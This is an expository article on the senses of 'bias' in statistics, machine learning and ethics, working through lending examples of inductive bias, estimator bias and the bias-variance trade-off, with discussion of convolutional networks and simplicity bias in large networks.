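# The meanings of "bias" in statistics, fairness and value alignment

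## What it means to call something biased

The word "bias" has different meanings in statistics, machine learning, psychology and ethics. Suppose a bank uses a computer model built from its past loan records to predict which new applicants will fail to repay. Someone who says "this lending model is biased" could mean any of four things.

Someone who calls a bank's loan model biased may mean that the method used to build it favours some rules over others that fit the past loans equally well, which is an inductive bias. For example, the method might allow only rules that add up points for income and credit history. The speaker may instead mean that the method gets some number wrong on average, which is an estimator bias. Suppose the bank drew a thousand fresh samples of past loans and used each to estimate the share of self-employed borrowers who default. If the estimates averaged 12 per cent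 and the true share were 10 per cent, the estimator bias would be two percentage points. The complaint could also be about sampling bias in the records, which may all come from city branches although the bank lends across the whole country. Or it could be about social bias, the systematic treatment or portrayal of social groups in a way that people judge unfair. For example, the model might turn down 30 per cent of the reliable applicants from one ethnic group and 15 per cent of those from another.

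These facts call for different remedies, because adding records from country branches would correct the sampling bias but would not change the preference for point-adding rules. Two further senses of "bias" matter when discussing people or chatbots. In psychology, cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a standard of rationality. Political bias is the systematic favouring of one side in a political dispute.

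### A systematic departure from a standard

The word "bias" entered English in the 1500s, and its current senses go back to the game of lawn bowls, as the philosopher Thomas Kelly explains in a book excerpt printed in Princeton Alumni Weekly. Makers weighted one side of each ball, usually with lead, so that it rolled in a curve. The curve gave the game much of its interest, so the weighting was not a defect. But the ball always veered in the same direction from the straight path an evenly balanced one would have taken.

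Danks and London (2017) build on this older, more neutral idea in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, defining bias as "deviation from a standard". There are as many types of bias as there are standards, and the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the US figures they cite, women are 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the make-up of the population. Deciding whether either deviates from a moral standard takes further argument about what the distribution of jobs ought to be and what produced the current one.

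Danks and London's other main example is a self-driving car trained only on driving in Pittsburgh. It may have no bias relative to how people drive there, but it has a good deal relative to how people drive across the United States, where its makers mean to sell it, because it has picked up local customs. They also describe a case in which developers would add a statistical bias on purpose to avoid a moral one. A program that helps to allocate healthcare will shape the future health of the population, so its developers might train it on data that reflect the distribution they want instead of the one they find.

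*Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) adds that the deviation must be systematic, and that it can lie in an algorithm's output, performance or impact. Its example is a model that predicts which students will succeed at a university. The predictions are statistically biased if they differ systematically from the past records, and morally biased if, for example, they depend in illegitimate ways on a student's gender. The same code can be unbiased at one university and biased at another, because the students and purposes differ.

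Kelly's *Bias* (2022) is the fullest philosophical treatment. Its "norm-theoretic" account defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or a standard of correctness. Because the departure must be systematic, a basketball referee whose mistakes fall at random on both teams is incompetent but not biased. Kelly also distinguishes biased processes from biased outcomes. A review in Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a poll of only one city's residents. The process is biased, but the outcome is unbiased if the city happens to match the population of the United States perfectly.

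Critics find the definition too broad. A reviewer of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a referee who misunderstands one rule and always penalises the attacker when the defender is at fault. The referee's errors are systematic, but they go against both teams equally often and so favour neither. Kelly himself raises the similar cases of a person who always mispronounces a certain word and a person who repeats the same mistake in long division. He defends his account as an explication, a sharpened version of an everyday concept that may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The reviewer replies that systematic errors of logic are hardly marginal.

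Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, raise the same objection to Danks and London, that if any deviation from a standard were a bias, every crime would be one. Drawing on a later part of Kelly's book, they define bias as the violation of a *symmetry* standard that is relevant in the context. A symmetry standard is roughly a rule that one should treat like cases alike. This definition correctly classifies the confused referee as unbiased. It also covers the lending examples, since the bank's method treats equally well-fitting rules unequally, its errors do not balance out above and below the true value, its records overrepresent cities, and its decisions differ for people who are equally likely to repay.

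The repaired definition leaves open which cases count as alike. An admissions office that prefers better-qualified applicants treats people differently without being biased, but saying so assumes that qualifications are the relevant likeness. So neither version works as a mechanical test for telling bias from other faults. We can still use the definition to see when a charge of bias is incomplete. Danks and London likewise conclude that anyone who asserts a bias, especially a harmful one, should say which standard they have in mind.

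### Bias with and without blame

In everyday speech, calling something "biased" is an accusation, but some philosophers deliberately use the word without implying blame. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, starts from a bent coin, which lands on one face more often than the other. Stage magicians use such coins to delight their audiences. Using one is wrong only when somebody bets with it against people who think it is fair.

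Antony's larger reason for neutrality is underdetermination, which means that the same data fit many incompatible general conclusions. A child works out a grammar from a limited number of sentences, and the brain turns the flat image the eye receives into a scene with depth. In each case something besides the evidence has to determine the conclusion, and Antony calls it bias. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, gives the standard example from vision science. People see a shaded circle on a page as a bump or a hollow, depending on which edge is dark, because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. This assumption is usually right outdoors, under the sun, but it misleads on a flat page. Johnson points to a close parallel in computer science, where Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learning program with no bias could not generalise at all.

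Johnson's "functional" account therefore defines a bias as whatever guides a system to some conclusions over others when the evidence fits them all. This usefully broadens the term. Johnson imagines three evaluators who reject Mary, an applicant to graduate school in mathematics. The first has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought. The second professes equality but finds that Mary seems less suitable. The third is a computer program trained on past admissions, in which most of the successful students were men. All three get from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable", so the functional account counts them all as biased, while an account that required a prejudiced belief would count only the first.

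On the functional account, calling something biased no longer condemns it. Johnson accepts this and grants that the account needs a second theory to separate bad biases from good ones. Antony proposes that a bad bias is a harmless tendency at work in the wrong context. This works for a biased coin, but for prejudice one still needs a standard for saying which contexts are wrong. Antony recognizes a version of this problem and calls it the Bias Paradox: if nobody can be impartial, it is unclear on what grounds anyone can object to partiality.

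Kelly's account treats calling something biased as mainly an accusation, which helps to explain how people quarrel about bias. Each side judges the other by its own norms and finds a departure, but finds none in itself. Kelly also allows a second sense that carries no criticism, as when a coin is called biased. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that this sense exists. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), denies that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. It also argues, against Johnson, that many central cases of bias do not involve underdetermination. This objection has force in the case of a referee who has a perfect view of a foul by the home side but waves play on, because the evidence leaves no gap for bias to fill.

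Critics of the technology industry worry that the term "algorithmic bias" is too mild, because it is abstract enough to make racism or misogyny sound like a technical accident for which nobody is responsible. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports this view, even though it defines the term with words that imply blame, such as "prejudicial" and "unjust".

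It is sensible to use separate words for the neutral concept and the complaint. In *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2022), Ekstrand, Das and colleagues use "bias" for a fact about a system, a systematic deviation from some target, and "fairness" for the moral or legal judgement. On this usage, some biases are unfair in themselves, some cause unfairness, some have no bearing on it, and developers introduce a few to correct it. But as Ekstrand and colleagues note, Friedman and Nissenbaum's influential 1996 study of bias in computer systems used "bias" to mean roughly "unfairness" in this sense.

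Separating the meanings of "bias" helps prevent faulty inferences from one to another. Every learning program has a bias in Mitchell's sense, but this alone does not show that every learning program is unfair, or that complaints about unfair programs are naive because bias is unavoidable. Any further argument from what a learner needs to moral or political values has to be judged on its merits.

### Three questions to ask of any bias

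Most confusions of this kind clear up if one asks what departs, from which standard, and averaged over what.

| Sense | What departs | From which standard | Averaged over what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive bias | A learner's choice among rules | Equal treatment of rules that fit the data equally well | Nothing, for a single choice; possible problems, when one compares how well learners do |
| Estimator bias | The estimates a method gives | The true value | Repeated samples |
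| Sampling bias | The collected data | The population they should represent | Members of that population |
| Social bias | Decisions about groups, or portrayals of them | A fairness rule, a law or a moral norm | People in each group |
| Cognitive bias | Human judgements or choices | Rationality | People, or repeated judgements |
| Political bias | A speaker's or a system's answers | Some idea of neutrality | Questions or prompts |

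People usually call something biased without stating the standard they are judging it against. Davat, in *What is the meaning of "bias" in AI?*, suggests that talk of AI bias conflates three unstated norms: sound scientific method, the "rational" decision of economic theory, and an ideal society. A promise to "unbias" a system means something different under each. When the norm is an ideal society, Davat thinks "rebiasing" would be a more honest word, because the developers are steering the system towards what people consider ethical at a given time.

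The question of which people to average over gets less attention, but it can change whether a model counts as biased. Suppose the bank has two equally large groups of applicants, and 10 per cent of each would default. The model predicts a default rate of 15 per cent for one group and 5 per cent for the other. Its average prediction across all applicants is 10 per cent, which is correct, but its predictions are five points too high for the first group and five points too low for the second. A manager could therefore call the model unbiased and an applicant call it biased, with both calculating correctly, because one averaged over all applicants and the other within each group.

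### From training data to a trained model

Answering "what departs?" for a machine requires a few terms from supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples that come with the right answer. These examples are called training data. In the bank's case, each example describes one past borrower by features, such as income and credit history, and has a label, "repaid" or "defaulted".

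Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya will taste good. The newcomer tastes some papayas and notes the results. A hypothesis is any rule that predicts taste from colour and softness. The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner may choose from, which the learner fixes before looking at the data. It might contain every rule of the form "tasty if the colour lies between these two shades and the softness between these two degrees". Each such rule marks out a rectangle on a chart of colour against softness.

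Restricting the class in this way is one form of inductive bias. Without it, a learner can overfit, choosing a rule that fits the training data but predicts new cases badly. The textbook's example is the rule "tasty if it exactly matches a papaya I have tasted and liked, otherwise not tasty". This rule makes no mistakes on the training data, but in the example half of all papayas are tasty, so it is wrong about half of the new ones.

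A prior is a gentler way to prefer some rules over others. It is the probability distribution that a learner assigns to the hypotheses before seeing the data. If a learner gives one rule a probability of 0.8 and its only rival 0.2, and the data are equally probable under both, the odds remain four to one, and the preference for the first rule comes entirely from the prior.

The loss function assigns a number to each prediction error according to how bad it is. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) say in *Bias in Machine Learning* that the most common choice is the squared difference between prediction and label. If the label for default is 1, then a prediction of 0.2 for a borrower who defaulted has a loss of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and a prediction of 0.7 has a loss of only 0.09. Training searches the hypothesis class for the rule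 with the smallest total loss on the training data.

People use "the algorithm" to mean either the learning algorithm, which is the procedure that turns data into a rule, or the trained model, which is the resulting rule. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write *A* for the learning algorithm, *S* for the training data and *A*(*S*) for the trained model, so the same *A* gives different models when *S* changes. The model in the car from Pittsburgh was biased for driving in the rest of the country, however neutral its learning algorithm may have been.

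Inductive bias is a property of *A*. So is estimator bias, given a population and a sample size, because it concerns the average over all the samples that the bank might have drawn. But an applicant deals with the one model that the bank actually trained, and complaints of social bias are usually about that model. Fazelpour and Danks observe that discussions of algorithmic bias are nearly always about the model in this sense. Knowing the model may still not be enough to tell whether it is biased, because its effects depend on how people use it. In Fazelpour and Danks's university example, a prediction of low first-year grades could exclude minority students if the university used it to decide on admission or financial aid. The same code could help those students if the university used it to decide who gets extra support.

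## Inductive bias: the assumptions a learner needs

The technical use of "bias" in machine learning goes back to *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, a 1980 report by Tom Mitchell, then a computer scientist at Rutgers University. Mitchell argued that a program that learns from examples needs some basis beyond the examples for choosing among the general rules that fit them. According to *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and DesJardins, 1995), he counted as a bias anything that leads a program to prefer one general rule to another, apart from whether the rules fit the examples.

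### A bank with eight kinds of borrower

A small version of the bank's problem shows why a learner needs such a basis. Suppose the bank records three yes/no features of each borrower: a steady income, a clean credit history and home ownership. If we write the features in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, 110 stands for a borrower with a steady income and a clean history but no home. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of borrower. Assume that all borrowers of one kind behave alike. A complete rule labels each kind "repays" or "defaults", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

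The bank's records cover five of the eight kinds. Borrowers of kinds 111 and 110 repaid, while those of kinds 011, 101 and 000 defaulted. Only 2³ = 8 of the 256 labellings agree with all five records, one for each way of labelling the three kinds the bank has never seen. For an applicant of kind 100, four of these eight labellings predict repayment and four predict default. The same even split holds for the other two unseen kinds.

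The tie would arise with any numbers. If a labelling fits the records and predicts that 100 will repay, reversing that one prediction gives another labelling that fits equally well, because the records contain nobody of kind 100. The same is true of any unseen kind, so the labellings that fit always split evenly on it. More data do not break the tie for the kinds that remain unseen. If the bank learned that 001 defaults, the four remaining labellings would still split two to two on 010 and on 100. With thirty features there would be over a billion kinds of borrower, so a bank with a million past loans would face a tie on nearly every kind.

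Now suppose the bank allows only conjunctions, which are rules that join requirements with "and", such as "steady income and no home". For each feature, a conjunction can require a yes, require a no or ignore the feature. With three features, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 conjunctions, including the one that ignores all three and accepts everybody.

Borrowers 111 and 110 both repaid, so the rule must ignore home ownership and cannot require a "no" for income or credit history. Four candidates remain: "income and history", "income", "history" and "accept everybody". Borrower 101 had a steady income and defaulted, which rules out "income". Borrower 011 had a clean history and defaulted, which rules out "history". Any of the three defaults rules out "accept everybody". Only "steady income and clean credit history" remains, and it gives a prediction for every applicant.

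| Kind of borrower | In the records | Predictions of the eight labellings that fit | Prediction of the one conjunction that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Repaid | All repay | Repays |
| 110 | Repaid | All repay | Repays |
| 101 | Defaulted | All default | Defaults |
| 011 | Defaulted | All default | Defaults |
| 000 | Defaulted | All default | Defaults |
| 100 | Not seen | Four repay, four default | Defaults |
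| 010 | Not seen | Four repay, four default | Defaults |
| 001 | Not seen | Four repay, four default | Defaults |

The five records are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the restriction to conjunctions, which the bank adopted before it looked at the records.

Lecture notes by Riddle (1998) define a learner's inductive bias as any minimal set of assertions from which, together with the training data and the description of a new case, the learner's answer follows by deduction. Here the assertion is "the true rule is a conjunction". Anyone who accepts it, along with the five records, must conclude that an applicant of kind 100 will default. The definition is useful because it expresses how the program generalizes as a claim that people can dispute.

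### Strong biases and correct biases

The phrase "inductive bias" soon became standard. In *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, Haussler (1986) measured the strength of several biases, including the restriction to conjunctions, and related it to how well a program learns. Paul Utgoff, Mitchell's co-author, turned his Rutgers dissertation on the subject into a book, *Machine Learning of Inductive Bias*.

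*Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) distinguishes the strength of a bias from its appropriateness. A bias is strong to the extent that it leaves few hypotheses to consider, and appropriate to the extent that it leads to correct conclusions. Allowing only 27 of 256 labellings is a strong bias, but whether it is appropriate depends on how borrowers behave.

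A learner that gives equal weight to every rule that fits its data can do no better than guess on unseen cases. It therefore needs an inductive bias, which is a preference for some of those rules over others. People judge an inductive bias by how well it fits the problem.

Gordon and DesJardins illustrate a good and a bad fit with toy blocks. A learner has to work out which blocks stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube stay put and a small red sphere roll off. A learner that prefers to describe blocks by size and colour may conclude that small blue blocks are stable. One that uses only shape will conclude that cubes are stable. Both rules fit the two examples, but they disagree about a small blue sphere. The second learner correctly predicts that it will roll off, because stability depends on shape. If the task had been to predict which blocks a child would pick up, colour might have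 served better.

A learner can sometimes discover that its bias is wrong. If the bank lent to someone of kind 001 and was repaid, no conjunction would fit its records any longer. Utgoff and Mitchell treat this as proof that a bias is inappropriate, provided the labels are correct. Their remedy is to enlarge the language used to express the program's rules. In their example, a program is learning when to use a certain method for integrating powers of the cosine. The method works for the fifth and seventh powers, but the program's language has no term for "odd integer". One repair is to add the description "fifth or seventh power", which fits the examples but does not extend to the ninth. Another is to trace back through the steps of the solution to see what made them work, which yields "odd integer" as a new term.

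The bank might never find out, however. Its rule predicts that applicants of kind 001 will default, so the bank turns them away and never records whether they would have repaid.

Some programs change their bias as they learn. In *How to Shift Bias*, Turney explains that a strong bias speeds up the search for a rule and makes the learner less sensitive to noise in the data, but does more damage if it is wrong. Turney's 1996 simulations suggest starting with a weak bias and gradually moving to a strong one, much as evolution can replace a learned behaviour with an instinct when the environment is stable. Gordon and DesJardins point out that a system that shifts its bias is also biased in how it makes those shifts.

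### Restriction and preference

The bank considers only conjunctions, which is a restriction bias. It limits the hypothesis class, so no amount of data can lead the learner to a rule outside it. A preference bias allows more rules but ranks them, and enough data can overturn the ranking. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, mention examples that show the difference. A linear model can draw only straight boundaries between groups, which is a restriction. A method that gives each new case the label of its nearest neighbours can draw a boundary of almost any shape, but it favours rules that give similar cases the same label.

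A prior is one way to express a preference. Suppose the bank allows all 256 labellings but gives half of the prior probability to the 27 conjunctions and half to the other 229 labellings, dividing each half equally. Each conjunction then starts out about eight and a half times as probable as any other labelling. The five records leave the same eight labellings as before, but they are no longer all equally probable. The surviving conjunction and three of the others predict that 100 will default, and their combined probability is about 74 per cent.

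If a borrower of kind 001 then repays, the conjunction is ruled out. A bank that allowed only conjunctions would have no rule left, but this one still has four, so it can correct its mistake. Because those four are equally probable, the bank again gives even odds that borrowers of kinds 010 and 100 will repay.

Another way to express a preference is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss so that training balances fit to the data against some other quality. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates it with curve fitting. A polynomial adds up powers of *x*, each multiplied by a coefficient, and one with high powers can bend to pass through almost any set of points. Wilson's penalty multiplies the square of each coefficient by a number that grows with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, training produces a straight line, because bending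 would increase the penalty without improving the fit. If the data follow a curve, the better fit from bending can outweigh the penalty. In Wilson's tests on three problems, a penalised polynomial of order 15 did at least as well at every sample size as an unpenalised one of order 15 and one restricted to order 2.

Even without a penalty, the training method can favour some rules over others. Suppose a model multiplies feature *a* by one weight and feature *b* by another, then adds the results to predict a number. Its only training example has *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and the label 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly, including (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3). The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If it starts from (0, 0), it changes both weights by the same amount at each step, because *a* and *b* are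 equal in the example, so it stops at (1, 1). For a new case with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the model then predicts 1, whereas weights of (2, 0) would give 2 and (5, −3) would give 5.

The pair (1, 1) has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that a similar result holds for linear models in general. The paper calls such a bias implicit, because nobody designed the algorithm to have it.

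### Knowledge built into a digit reader

Engineers can also build an inductive bias into a model on purpose, using what they know about the task. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a well-known early case, a neural network trained to read zip codes from mail passing through Buffalo, New York. A neural network consists of layers of simple units that each combine their inputs using adjustable weights. Every setting of the weights is one hypothesis, and training is the search for a good one.

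The images were grids of 16 by 16 pixels. Le Cun and colleagues argued that a network powerful enough for the task would have far too many weights to generalise if every unit were connected to every unit in the previous layer. They built two pieces of knowledge about shapes into the network. First, one can recognise a shape by detecting local features and combining them, so each unit in the first layer receives only a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Second, a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere, so the 576 units that look for the same feature in different places all use the same weights.

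Such a group needs only 26 weights, one for each of the 25 pixels in a patch and one constant. (Engineers also call this constant a "bias", in another sense of the word.) If each of the group's 576 units had its own weights, the group would need 576 × 26 = 14,976. The whole network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights. Other layers average over neighbouring units, so a small shift or distortion of a digit makes little difference.

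After training on 9,840 digits, the network misread 3.4 per cent of 2,707 new ones. Le Cun and colleagues did not test a fully connected network on the same data, so this figure alone does not show how much the built-in knowledge helped. They cited earlier experiments with simpler images as evidence that a network's architecture strongly affects how well it generalises. A companion article, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), concludes that constraints from the task can greatly improve generalisation.

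Networks of this kind became known as convolutional networks, after the mathematical name for scanning an image with one set of weights. Their bias suits digits because a 7 is still a 7 when it moves two pixels to the left. An equally strong bias could have been wrong for the task. If the designers had also built in the assumption that rotation doesn't matter, the network would have had trouble distinguishing a 6 from a 9.

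Sharing weights is a restriction, but Wilson points out that a designer can turn it into a preference by starting with a fully connected network and penalizing weights that depart from the convolutional pattern. Wilson reports experiments with a more practical version, in which the softer bias often worked as well as the strict one on data with an exact symmetry. On data with only an approximate symmetry, or none, it worked much better than the strict one.

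### The soft preferences of large networks

For a long time, researchers explained a learner's ability to generalise mainly by the small size of its hypothesis class, which kept it from fitting arbitrary data. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Zhang and others that made this explanation hard to maintain for large networks. Zhang's team replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones. Ordinary networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, so their hypothesis classes must be large enough to fit pure noise. Yet the same networks classified new images well when trained on the true labels, even without the usual forms of regularisation.

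Mitchell's argument still applies here. Many settings of the weights fit the training images perfectly but give different predictions for new ones, so something must favour the settings that generalise. Wilson's answer is a "soft inductive bias", which combines a very flexible hypothesis class with a preference for simple solutions among those that fit.

Researchers disagree about where this preference comes from. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) describes two explanations. One is that it comes from the training method, as in the example with two weights. The other is that the settings that generalise well take up more room among all possible settings, so almost any search will find them. Wilson cites an experiment in favour of the second view, in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a setting that fitted the training data. The resulting networks generalised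 about as well as normally trained ones.

Studies of untrained networks also suggest that the training method is not the only source of inductive bias. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models favour simple number sequences even when their weights are still random. *Neural Redshift* (2024) adds that a strong inductive bias need not limit what a network can learn, because standard networks have strong preferences and can still represent practically any function. But *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) acknowledges that training may also contribute useful biases, and treats simplicity as one of many biases that networks probably have.

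Turney wrote in 1996 that a network's bias is generally inversely proportional to its number of weights. This is reasonable for restrictions, since a larger network can represent more functions, but preferences seem to get stronger with size. Goldblum and colleagues found that larger and better versions of the language model GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly, and Wilson reports that larger networks can often be compressed into smaller files after training.

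Whether a preference for simplicity *explains* good generalisation is still in dispute. Wilson argues that it does, and that the necessary mathematics is decades old. Before seeing the data, give each rule *h* a prior probability *P*(*h*). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of *n* training examples, every rule satisfies

error on new cases ≤ error on training data + √[(ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*].

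The formula does not include the size of the hypothesis class. Suppose the prior halves with each extra bit needed to write a rule down, there are 10,000 training examples, and δ = 0.05. A rule of 100 bits that fits the training data perfectly will then have an error of at most 6 per cent on new cases, and a rule of 1,000 bits at most 19 per cent. Memorising 10,000 random yes/no labels takes about 10,000 bits, which raises the limit to 59 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. The same learner can therefore have a useful guarantee on real data but not on random labels. Wilson cites a bound of this type that limits the error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6 per cent on a standard image test.

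Sterkenburg and colleagues accept such bounds but think the explanation they provide is incomplete. In the older theory, a theorem connects good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole hypothesis class, measured by how flexibly the class can fit data. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual rule. The formula above holds for any prior, including one that favours complicated rules. It gives a useful guarantee only if the prior favours rules that fit the data, and whether it does depends on the problem.

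A rule's simplicity also depends on the language it is written in. "Exactly one of income and history" is a long rule in a language that has only "and", "or" and "not", but a short one in a language with a single word for "exactly one of". Choosing the language is therefore part of the bias. Sterkenburg and colleagues seem right that we can use the formula to certify a rule once training has found it, but not to show in advance that simple rules will fit.

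The missing step is an assumption about data, and there is evidence for it. Goldblum and colleagues showed that networks can compress the labels of many real datasets far below the size that random labels would need. They also arranged tables of data, including records of airline delays, as images and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks generalised provably well, although the tables lacked the spatial structure that convolutional networks are designed to use. This supports the idea that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle many problems.

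The preference for simple solutions may not suit every problem. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) changed the preferences of networks by learning a new activation function for each of several datasets. An activation function is the formula that each unit applies to its combined input. The new functions improved predictions, and the gains came from more complex solutions. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the same research found the standard function close to optimal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables like a bank's loan records.

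## Estimator bias: systematic error averaged over samples

Inductive bias concerns how a learner chooses among rules. Estimator bias concerns how far a method's answers lie, on average, from the truth. An estimator is a procedure that turns a sample into a guess about an unknown quantity, such as the share of a bank's borrowers who repay. If θ is the true value and θ̂ the estimate, then, as Wong (2022), in *Biases*, defines it,

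bias = E[θ̂] − θ,

where E means the average over all the samples one might have drawn. An estimator is unbiased if this difference is zero.

A standard example is the variance, a measure of spread equal to the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. *Word of the Week*, a glossary column on Statistics.com, notes that the variance of a sample tends to be too low, and that dividing by *n* − 1 instead of the sample size *n* removes the bias.

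Suppose half of all borrowers repay (1) and half default (0), so the true variance is 0.25. A clerk draws two borrowers at random. The four possible samples are 11, 10, 01 and 00, all equally likely. Dividing the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean by 2 gives variance estimates of 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.125, so this method is biased. Dividing by 1 gives 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25, so this method is unbiased. But every one of its estimates is off by 0.25, while the biased method is exactly right half the time.

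Wong calls statistical bias "generally bad" because it means the estimates are not as close to the truth as they could be. This is true of the estimates' average, but the clerk has only one sample, and the error of a single estimate also depends on how widely the estimates spread.

### Splitting the error in two

The usual measure of an estimator's overall accuracy is its mean squared error, E[(θ̂ − θ)²]. Write *m* for the average estimate, E[θ̂]. The error of any one estimate has two parts:

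θ̂ − θ = (θ̂ − *m*) + (*m* − θ).

Squaring both sides gives

(θ̂ − θ)² = (θ̂ − *m*)² + 2(θ̂ − *m*)(*m* − θ) + (*m* − θ)².

Now average over all samples. The middle term disappears, because *m* − θ is a fixed number and θ̂ − *m* averages zero. What remains is

mean squared error = variance + bias².

In the clerk's case, the unbiased method's mean squared error equals its variance, 0.0625. The biased method has a squared bias of 0.125² = 0.015625 and a variance of the same size, so its mean squared error is 0.03125, half that of the unbiased method.

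### A small group's repayment rate

A bank might accept some bias for the same reason. Suppose it wants to estimate the repayment rate of a small group of borrowers but has only 10 records from that group. The share of the 10 who repaid is an unbiased estimate if the records are a random sample, but it varies a lot from one sample to the next. The bank also knows that 80 per cent of all its borrowers repay, so it averages the group's sample rate with 80 per cent.

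If the group's true rate is 0.60, the blended estimate averages (0.60 + 0.80)/2 = 0.70, a bias of +0.10. The sample rate has a variance of 0.60 × 0.40/10 = 0.024, and giving it half the weight divides that variance by four, to 0.006. The blended estimate's mean squared error is therefore 0.10² + 0.006 = 0.016, compared with 0.024 for the sample rate alone.

| Group's true rate | Average blended estimate | Bias | Variance | Squared error, blended | Squared error, sample rate alone |
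|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.00225 | 0.00475 | 0.009 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.006 | 0.046 | 0.024 |

Blending helps if the group's true rate is between about 0.53 and 0.93. Outside that range, the bias adds more error than the lower variance removes. For a group with a true rate of 0.60, the two methods are equally accurate at 18 records. With more records, the plain sample rate is better, because extra records reduce the variance but leave the bias of 0.10 unchanged. A sensible bank would give the overall rate less weight as it collected more records.

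The blend is also an example of inductive bias. The bank would get the same estimate by adding ten imaginary borrowers, eight of whom repaid, to the group's records. That amounts to a prior belief that the group resembles everyone else.

The same rule overestimates one group's repayment rate and underestimates another's. If the true rates are 0.60 and 0.90, the estimates average 0.70 and 0.85, which halves the gap. A bank that set interest rates this way would tend to charge the more reliable group too much, even though blending makes the estimate for each group more accurate. Whether this wrongs that group depends on a fairness rule, which the formula does not contain.

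### From single numbers to learners

*Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) applied this analysis to neural networks, replacing the single number θ̂ with a prediction rule. Let *f*(*x*; *D*) be the prediction that a model trained on data *D* makes for a case with features *x*, and let *r*(*x*) be the true average outcome for such cases. At each *x*, the bias is the gap between *r*(*x*) and the average prediction over all training sets of the same size. The variance is the spread of the predictions around that average.

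Predicting an individual outcome adds a third source of error. Even someone who knows that 60 per cent of a group repays cannot say whether the next borrower will. For a new outcome *y*,

E[(*y* − *f*(*x*; *D*))²] = noise + bias² + variance,

where the noise is the variance of *y* itself. In the group with a true rate of 0.60, the noise is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The total is 0.264 with the plain sample rate and 0.256 with the blend, so nearly all of the error is out of reach of any estimator that has only these features to go on.

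Geman and colleagues illustrated the two kinds of error with the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the average outcome of the *k* training examples most similar to the new case. If *k* is the size of the whole training set, every case gets the same prediction, which hardly changes from one sample to the next but is "systematically biased toward the population response", like the bank's blend. If *k* is 1, the bias is small, but each prediction depends on a single example and so varies more from sample to sample. A value in between usually works best.

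They pointed out that the same method may be biased on one problem and unbiased on another, so a learner's estimator bias is undefined until someone specifies what it is learning. In their lending example, a standard statistical model assumes a particular linear relationship between an applicant's finances and the chance of repayment, and it would be "too biased" if that assumption were badly wrong. A lender with many thousands of past loans and only 20 or so variables can use a more flexible method, because so much data keeps the variance down.

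Geman and colleagues thought that no realistic training set for vision or speech would cover all the variation, such as all the ways of writing a letter. A flexible learner would therefore have too much variance, and engineers would have to build in the right biases by hand. They called such a bias "harmless" if the rules the learner can still choose from include a good approximation to the truth. As an example, they compared two versions of the nearest-neighbour method on handwritten numerals. One counted the pixels that differed between two images. The other measured how far one image had to be stretched to match another, ignoring shifts, and made significantly fewer errors. A neural network trained on the raw pixels did about as well as the pixel-counting version.

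### Measuring bias and variance in a learner

Dietterich and Kong (1995), in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*, compare the two technical senses of "bias". Their simplest example is a learner that fits straight lines to a sine wave. The learner's inductive bias is its restriction to lines, and its estimator bias is the error that remains at each bump of the wave after averaging the lines fitted to many training sets.

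Dietterich and Kong then measured bias and variance for C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions, each about one feature, so on a chart of two features it can draw only horizontal and vertical boundaries. They generated 200 training sets of 200 examples each and tested the resulting trees on a grid of 22,801 points. Because the task was classification, they needed a new definition of bias. They counted a point as a bias error if more than half of the trees misclassified it, and defined variance as the trees' average number of errors minus the number of bias errors.

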